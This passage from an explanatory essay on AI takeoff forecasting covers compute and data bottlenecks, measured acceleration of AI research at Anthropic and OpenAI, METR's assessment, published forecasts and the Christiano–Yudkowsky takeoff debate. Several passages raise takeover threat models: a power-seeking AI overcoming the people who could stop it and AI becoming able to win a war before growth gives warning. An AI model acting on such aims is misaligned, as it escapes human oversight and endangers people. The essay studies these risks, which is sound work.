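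Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to give a large one-time gain but not to remove the limit. To find the limit, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Hardly anyone has studied this question, so the published estimates of r are less trustworthy for predicting when an explosion would happen than for arguing that one is possible.

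### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other development work. A software explosion would multiply the number of researchers, but they would all have to share the same chips.

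Ho and Whitfill estimate how much this matters. They guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing and one-third on people, and use these shares as weights:

research input = L^(1/3) × K^(2/3)

If the computing power available for experiments (K) stays the same, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by only 26%. This divides every estimate of r by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the others are lower. The central forecast then changes from explosive progress to progress that gradually slows.

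The formula may be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how well researchers can substitute careful thought for experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a version in which thought is a somewhat worse substitute than the formula assumes. In that version, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today. A workforce a thousand times larger would make it about ten times as fast, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Such a limit rules out infinite growth, but at 30 times today's pace, a year of progress would still take only about 12 days.

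Whether a software explosion is possible depends mostly on whether small experiments are informative. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports research from the University of Chicago suggesting that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this problem. Each experiment would need less computing power, but the largest models would also become effectively bigger, so the experiments would have to grow by the same amount.

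However, researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a huge automated workforce might learn to do it much better. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large models because companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for and find other kinds of improvement.

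This friction seems the most likely to prevent a software explosion. It reverses the forecast under an ordinary assumption, and nobody outside the companies has the data to settle the question. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover, though tests at the largest scale would require the resources of a leading company.

### Data

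AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Some apparent progress in software may come from improvements in data, such as filtering out poor text, which developers can mostly benefit from only once.

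AI developers have found a partial way around this. A model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed, if a computer can check which ones did. This has worked well in mathematics and programming. It also suits much of AI research, since an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the result is better. In biology, by contrast, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory test.

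A shortage of data would therefore probably make an explosion speed up some abilities more than others before it stopped the explosion altogether. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in the near term in abilities that are easy to check than across the whole economy. They add that a narrow acceleration might later spread, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples. Among the abilities that could help win a war, hacking would probably improve faster than judging how an enemy government will react, because it is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer worked.

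### Tasks that resist automation

The standard model starts at the point when AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, the automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for them, as Amdahl's law implies. Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University (not the Jones who wrote the 1995 model), argues that the benefit of AI in any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process.

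Tadepalli turned this into a test for AI research. The standard model treats enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli avoids that assumption by separating progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it has mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

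An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the automated researchers end up waiting for people. If only capability improves, a company spreads the same number of automated researchers over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own r, and both values must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

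The estimate for capability comes from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Tadepalli uses the lengths of the tasks in METR's test to calculate that each doubling of this measure automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. The share left to people would then shrink quickly but never reach zero.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs:

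| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met, so an explosion follows | 49% |
| Only efficiency falls short | 37% |
| Only capability falls short | 7% |
| Both fall short | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and the model leaves out computing power for training and experiments. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so tasks that resist automation may matter less than slow gains in efficiency. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues find in their model of the wider economy that such tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

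Both results assume that automation keeps advancing through the remaining tasks. Tadepalli's method also treats longer tasks as harder and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length. But choosing a research direction might take an experienced person only an afternoon and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well. If AI remained unable to do a few short but essential tasks like this, the estimate of 3.45 would be much too high.

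AI may also help with only some kinds of improvement, in which case Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. Suppose the low-level code running on the chips achieves 50% of its maximum efficiency. AI might quickly bring it close to 100%, which would speed up progress for a while, but the code could never become more than twice as efficient as it was at the start. Someone who extrapolated from the spurt would wrongly predict an explosion.

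### Training runs and the length of each round

Training the next generation of automated researchers takes three months or more, and they can't start work until it is finished. In the standard model, there is no such delay, because every small improvement adds to the workforce immediately.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines AI that improves in rounds. He proves that its ability can't become infinite by any date unless the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, shrinks quickly towards zero. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period if each takes half as long as the one before, but not if they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on.

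This corrects the common inference from the standard model that any growth that keeps speeding up leads to infinity. With rounds of fixed length, growth can still accelerate, since each round may bring a larger improvement than the last. Software's doubling time can even shrink towards zero. Ord thinks people should expect this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, by default if there is an explosion. (Ord's r is 1 + λ − β, so his values aren't comparable with those above, although the threshold is 1 in both cases.)

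He considers it very unlikely that developers could shorten the rounds without limit. AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but improving these alone would soon stop helping. Better initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. In the scenario he finds plausible, progress first accelerates as automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

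Such delays would postpone an explosion even if they didn't prevent it. With the values that Chan and colleagues used, the tenfold pace arrives after about 27 months instead of 17 if improvements reach the automated researchers only once every three months.

Developers can save time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient so that it finishes sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to halve its training time can't use the same gain to train a more capable model. Nobody knows how much either method can speed up progress.

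Ord also doubts that measurements could show in time which kind of growth is under way. Small differences near the threshold lead to very different outcomes, and existing measures of AI ability are rough. Accelerating progress is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, because the relationship may change at a higher level of ability. The distinction may not matter much to people who need to respond, though. Ord points out that AI research could become dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate, just by running at ten times its present speed. A nine-month response would then span seven and a half years of progress at today's rate.

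## The pace measured inside AI companies, and the forecasts built on it

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some figures on how much of their research AI does. The figures rose quickly in 2026, but most count activity, such as the tasks AI completes or the code it writes. Estimating how much warning people would get requires different figures, on how fast the models are improving and how much of that improvement comes from AI.

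### Research that AI does by itself

Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. By August it was completing 26%. The share of the company's approved code written by AI had already risen from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

Neither share measures how much AI speeds up the work. If we generously assume that the 26% now takes no time and that people do the other 74% as before, Amdahl's law implies that the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because AI helps people with the other 74% too. It could also be smaller, because people give AI jobs they would never have bothered to do themselves, which raises AI's share without saving anyone time.

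Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

OpenAI measures whether AI succeeds at the tasks its researchers give it. It published a first set of measurements in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a second in a November follow-up with the same main title. For the first set, an AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs), estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and checked whether the agent had succeeded. This set excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome.

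According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Doubling an AI agent's success rate doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the task by hand. With a 23% success rate, the task takes 2.8 hours of the researcher's time on average, a saving of 6%. With a 46% success rate, it takes 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. That is a large improvement, but only for the part of the job that consists of such tasks.

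OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The success rate would rise even if the agents were no better, if researchers had learned which tasks agents are good at. But if researchers are now giving them harder tasks, the agents have improved more than the figures show.

The amount of work agents do has grown even faster. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October, though some of the increase came from switching to more expensive models. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

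A survey question in the November report comes closer to measuring the effect on research. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Ho and Whitfill's formula, which gives computing twice the weight of labour, converts these answers into a speed-up. Losing 40% of the staff would reduce research input by 16%, and losing 30% of the computing power would reduce it by 21%. Agents that make up for such a loss make research 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Both the weights and the researchers' answers are guesses, but it is mildly reassuring that the two answers imply similar speed-ups.

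### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time workers inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

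METR's main advantage over outside observers was that it could see scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. It also learned when each model had become available to most employees, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A model may help with research for months before its launch, and a model that never launches leaves no public trace. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that someone looking only at public models could argue this.

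METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
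| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

The interval in the first row is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well. The overall judgement, which not everyone on the team agreed with, also draws on other evidence. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

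The most awkward of these results is the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep and the acceleration look larger than it is, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Progress could also have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as the biggest. METR guesses that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

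This guess allows a rough estimate of AI's own effect. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Progress would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. By the same calculation, it would be about 1.2 times as fast if the overall pace were 1.3, and about 2.1 times as fast if the pace were 3.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose where material had been removed, and it acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next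 year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, an omission that is especially important for forecasting.

There are still good reasons to take the result seriously. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming what it already believed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. It seems fairly well established that Anthropic's progress has sped up, at least on tasks with clear answers, but the figure of two is much less certain.

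It also differs slightly from what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

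The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy alongside the report, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

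### Faster at the desk

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate in informal polls on the company's messaging system in October. They said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence.

The two numbers are consistent, though. Under Ho and Whitfill's formula, multiplying labour by 12 without adding chips would multiply research input by only 2.3. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Each experiment still needs chips, and many will produce nothing useful.

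People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it, but believed that it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The AI systems of the time already did well on programming tests, so the experiment is also the best-known case of benchmark gains that didn't raise productivity.

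METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer systems but couldn't get reliable results, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. They held back tasks that they feared having to do by hand. Those were probably the tasks where it helped most, so the experiment would have understated the benefit of AI. The 19% figure is too old to describe current systems, and nobody has a good replacement for it.

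Surveys inside companies are weak evidence. In May, METR reviewed one that Anthropic had cited as evidence that its models couldn't automate research, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The same weaknesses apply to surveys that suggest the opposite, including the polls behind the twelvefold figure.

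### From 5% to 97.6% in mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The model also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

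The rise took 14 months, but its steepness partly reflects how benchmarks work. If most problems are about equally hard, a model that improves steadily will fail nearly all of them for a while, then quickly start solving nearly all of them. On the standard S-shaped curve through these two scores, a steadily improving system would go from 20% to 80% in about six months. The scores are therefore consistent with either a steady or an accelerating pace. Now that the tier is saturated, it can't measure further progress.

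FrontierMath is much better evidence about ability. It shows that AI can do long, difficult reasoning when the question is precise and someone can check the answer. AI systems have since gone beyond problems with known answers and produced new mathematical results. Some AI research tasks are also precise and checkable, such as making a program run faster without changing its output, but others aren't, such as deciding which of ten promising ideas deserves a month of an expensive cluster's time.

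Anthropic thinks public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside companies can. *When AI builds itself* gives another example of a benchmark that stopped being useful, CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating it 15 months later. Anthropic also notes that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The full title of METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

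### Evidence for a slower pace

At OpenAI, agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. The average success rate can therefore keep rising for a long time while the tasks agents do worst increasingly limit progress.

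The successes also involve more human help than they seem to. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. This debugging is a good test because the researcher doesn't know in advance what has gone wrong or where.

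AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes that the best agents still perform poorly on work without a fixed goal. It leaves open whether AI would have to overcome this weakness before it could improve itself without people.

These failures are a good reason to doubt that full automation is only months away. They are weaker evidence that progress will slow, because agents nearly tripled their success on four-to-eight-hour tasks in seven months. Progress can also keep speeding up while people still do the hardest parts, as seems to have happened at Anthropic this year.

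Revenue offers a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, since customers pay for what is useful to them. In the spring, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) had grown 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. In his November interview with Christiano, Patel asked why revenue growth was by then slowing if AI progress had doubled.

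Much of that earlier acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, not from any company speeding up. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The slowdown is about as hard to interpret. Competition can push prices down while usefulness rises, as Todd notes, and a company that gives more chips to its own researchers has fewer left to serve customers. Slower growth is evidence against the idea that each gain on the Epoch index is worth as much to users as the last one, but it is weak evidence about how fast AI research is going.

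### The forecasts

The table shows the best-known forecasts of late 2026 over the same periods, so that they are easier to compare. Figures with an asterisk are conversions, which assume that the event is equally likely in every month until the end of 2028. The others are the forecasters' own.

| Forecaster | Within a year | Before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | about 33% | 57%* |
| Kokotajlo | over 28%* | over 50% |
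| Erdil | 10%* | about 20% |

Christiano's figures are for superintelligence if developers don't slow down, while Kokotajlo's and Erdil's are for an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert. These events are similar enough to compare. Christiano and Kokotajlo roughly agree, and both put the yearly chance at about three times Erdil's estimate.

Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people couldn't match, partly because it would be good at learning from experience once it was operating outside. He is answering a natural objection to his forecast, which is that AI trained on digital tasks would be inept in the real world, where feedback is slow and situations are unfamiliar.

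Kokotajlo has made his forecasts at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. In Patel's debate between the two men, he said AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, with 2028 or 2029 as the alternatives. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and current weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data that models need to learn something new, to disappear fairly quickly. Mowshowitz reckons that, by METR's estimate, AI progress is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

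Both of Kokotajlo's steps have to happen in time. For the combined chance to exceed 50%, their individual chances must average about 70%, so he has to be fairly confident in both to make his forecast.

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, mainly doubts the second step, in which better software alone might produce ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the existing evidence is too thin to make this likely. He still expects AI to keep advancing, and for 2027 he expects systems that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His 2040 median is for full automation, which usually includes physical work, so it is for a later event than the one in the table.

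Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was that AI went from weak to dominant in mathematics faster than he had thought possible, which he treats as a preview of progress in other fields.

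Other forecasts extend a trend. Mowshowitz cites Todd's calculation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

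Dates like these depend heavily on the shape of the curve, and the two published figures, for March and August, fit several shapes. If the share of Anthropic's research that AI does by itself kept rising by five percentage points a month, its average rate between those months, it would reach 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points would pass 90% around January 2027. A curve that flattens once AI has taken over the easy work might never reach 50%.

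### Where the forecasters part ways

The forecasters disagree partly about how much AI helps today. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that better data could settle this. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, would expect powerful AI much sooner if the benefit proved higher than he thinks, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the benefit proved lower. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. METR's report implies about 1.7 times. By Greenblatt's standard, the higher figure is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, if METR's redacted evidence is as good as METR believes.

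The report does much less to settle Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo. They differ over what would happen if the number of automated researchers grew enormously while the supply of chips stayed about the same. Nobody observed that in 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, and that this may explain some of the increase in experiments. If the pace doubled while plenty of new chips were added, r could still be above or below 1.

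A third disagreement is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest of research. Patel's change of mind depends on AI research being enough like mathematics, and the debate he hosted ended on whether AI research is really verifiable. OpenAI's measurements suggest that this varies from task to task. If the tasks that are hard to check also turn out to determine the direction of research, Erdil's dates look more plausible than Kokotajlo's.

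Even without an explosion, the current pace would leave people with less time than they are used to. If Anthropic's progress stayed at twice its earlier rate, its models would improve as much before 2029 as they would have in about four years at the earlier rate. If the pace doubled again each year, they would gain about nine years' worth of progress.

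## Whether weaker AI would visibly change the world first

Even if outsiders can't easily measure progress inside AI companies, they might still see its effects. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that AI slightly weaker than the most powerful kind would transform the economy before the most powerful kind arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, disputed the essay passage by passage, and the two then debated it online (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). If Christiano is right, the warning period would probably last years and would show up in ordinary statistics, but if Yudkowsky is right, life could look fairly normal until shortly before AI could win a war.

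### Christiano's argument and his test

Christiano argues that a worse version of a machine is easier to build, so someone usually builds it sooner. He adds that slightly worse AI would affect growth and military power almost as much as the best AI. Many developers want to profit from AI, so they would use the weaker version rather than wait for the stronger one. He therefore expects earlier systems to have raised growth to, say, 50% a year before AI could double world output in a year.

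Christiano therefore expects world output to complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year, a prediction that people can check. When he wrote, output was growing at about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19% a year. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins, because otherwise any four years that included a one-year doubling would automatically satisfy the prediction.

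Here are two invented paths for annual growth:

| Year | Gradual path | Abrupt path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 18% | 4% |
| 4 | 25% | 5% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% |
| 6 | 70% | 6% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

On the gradual path, output more than doubles between the start of year 2 and the end of year 5, so Christiano's prediction holds. On the abrupt path, output grows by only 22% in the four years before the final leap. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

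Christiano calls his view slow takeoff, but it implies that AI affects the world sooner, relative to the arrival of superintelligence. If slightly weaker AI has almost as much military power, the evidence comes earlier, but AI may also be able to win a war earlier.

### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Yudkowsky agrees that a weaker version of a technology nearly always comes first, but denies that it must have a proportionate effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, it was close to doing so but produced hardly any power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a few new ideas to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in playing strength.

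Obstacles outside the technology can also hide progress. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if most of the delay is in testing and approval. AI that can drive a car has little effect if officials keep it off the roads. Yudkowsky therefore expects weaker AI to leave economic output roughly on trend until a system arrives that can bypass such obstacles. In 2021, he described his main expectation as growth of 5% a year, followed by everyone dying within seconds.

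Yudkowsky's main historical example is human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA but have far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, and technologies tend to improve steadily at whatever their makers are aiming for. Yudkowsky answers that the example still shows that a small change to a brain can make many new fields possible at once.

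Christiano's reply is a good reason to expect a smaller gap than the one between chimpanzees and people, since developers would notice and sell a system that was a tenth as useful. It doesn't rule out a sudden gain, because developers can only sell what they know how to build.

In *Hard takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky also argued that AI improving itself should either run out of improvements quickly or explode, and that only an unlikely balance of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. In the feedback model, exactly steady growth does require a single value of r, but a takeoff can last years whether r is above or below 1. This supports Christiano, although the model assumes there are no thresholds.

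A related claim is that AI would stay near human level only briefly. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a collection of Yudkowsky's statements on the subject, includes his remark that AI was roughly level with the best Go players for about a week in January 2016. If other abilities followed the same pattern, people would have little time to learn from AI about as capable as themselves.

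### How often technology has jumped

The most thorough evidence on sudden progress comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers looked for technologies that might have advanced abruptly, using their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They then chose measures for which they could find historical data, which gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

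AI Impacts expressed the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new technology now brings it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years' worth of progress, in five years, so the technology has arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than 10 years, called those of more than 100 years large, and judged which ones clearly broke with the earlier trend.

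Of the 88 jumps they found, 39 were large, but only 14 of these were also clear breaks. Ten events caused those 14. The table shows six of the ten.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
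| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Three of the ten events were new weapons, and the aircraft that made the 1919 flight was a modified bomber.

Nuclear weapons are the most striking case of sudden progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a critical mass of material to work, and followed a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But whether an invention looks like a sudden jump can depend on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per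 dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak.

A threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew about as fast as a good ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft became faster and flew further over the next 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, they crossed four times as fast as the fastest liner. Missiles followed a similar pattern, and Grace thinks anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have predicted that the first one to cross the Atlantic would break the record by a wide margin, because a ballistic missile has to fly extremely fast to cover that distance.

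This is encouraging for people who want a warning, provided they watch the right quantity. They would have learned a lot by tracking aircraft range, but nothing from the transatlantic record until 1919.

### What the base rate is worth

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump that was both large and clear. AI Impacts describes this as something like an upper bound on the rate for technology in general, because it searched specifically for jumps. It considered a technology only if someone suspected a jump, and collected data only if the technology then looked promising enough.

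*A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower figure of 8%. Its author judged that 12 of 50 technologies had seen a big discontinuity, and assumed that about a third of these, or 4, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

The chance of a jump in any particular decade is lower still. The trends averaged one large, clear jump per thousand years, or 1% per decade. That figure is probably too low for a modern technology with heavy investment, because the trends include long stretches of ancient history with few records, and nine of the ten events came after 1850.

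The count also depends on what trend the researchers expected. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It arrived about 400 years early compared with steady exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years early compared with a growth rate that rises over time, which fits the data on British warships better. A working feedback loop would also make the growth rate rise, so two people could disagree about whether the same AI result was a jump.

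AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the AlexNet system won a competition in 2012. This supports Christiano, but only against very large jumps. The study's main weakness for AI is that it wouldn't count a system that arrived two years early, even though two years was the whole transition in the short takeoff described at the start.

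### Economic output as an alarm

Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return may come before economic growth accelerates. The two events require different abilities and involve different delays. To raise world output noticeably, companies have to turn AI into products, get permission to use them and reorganise their work across much of the economy. An AI seeking power would only have to overcome the people who could stop it.

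Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European colonial expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. World output didn't really begin to accelerate until around 1850, so someone who had waited for faster growth as a warning would have been 150 years late. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy and accepts that with AI, faster growth might come first.

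Christiano has replied that companies can develop AI products much faster than they could develop products from earlier technologies, so AI could raise growth in the months or years before much better versions exist. This is plausible for software but less so for hospitals, construction and other industries that need permits and machinery, and those industries make up a large part of world output.

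Even on the gradual path above, people would need time to recognize that growth was speeding up. Growth of 5% in year 1 might be an ordinary boom. Growth of 10% in year 2 would be unmistakable, but statisticians would publish it in year 3. That would leave four years before the year in which output doubles, which is plenty for a nine-month response. But AI might become able to win a war well before then. If it could do so in the middle of year 3, the warning would come too late for that response, even if Christiano's prediction were correct.

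The objection is convincing but limited. Normal growth is only weak evidence that powerful AI hasn't arrived, though fast growth would be strong evidence that it had. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time, using systems that can detect sudden jumps as well as extrapolate trends.

### Hacking in the spring of 2026

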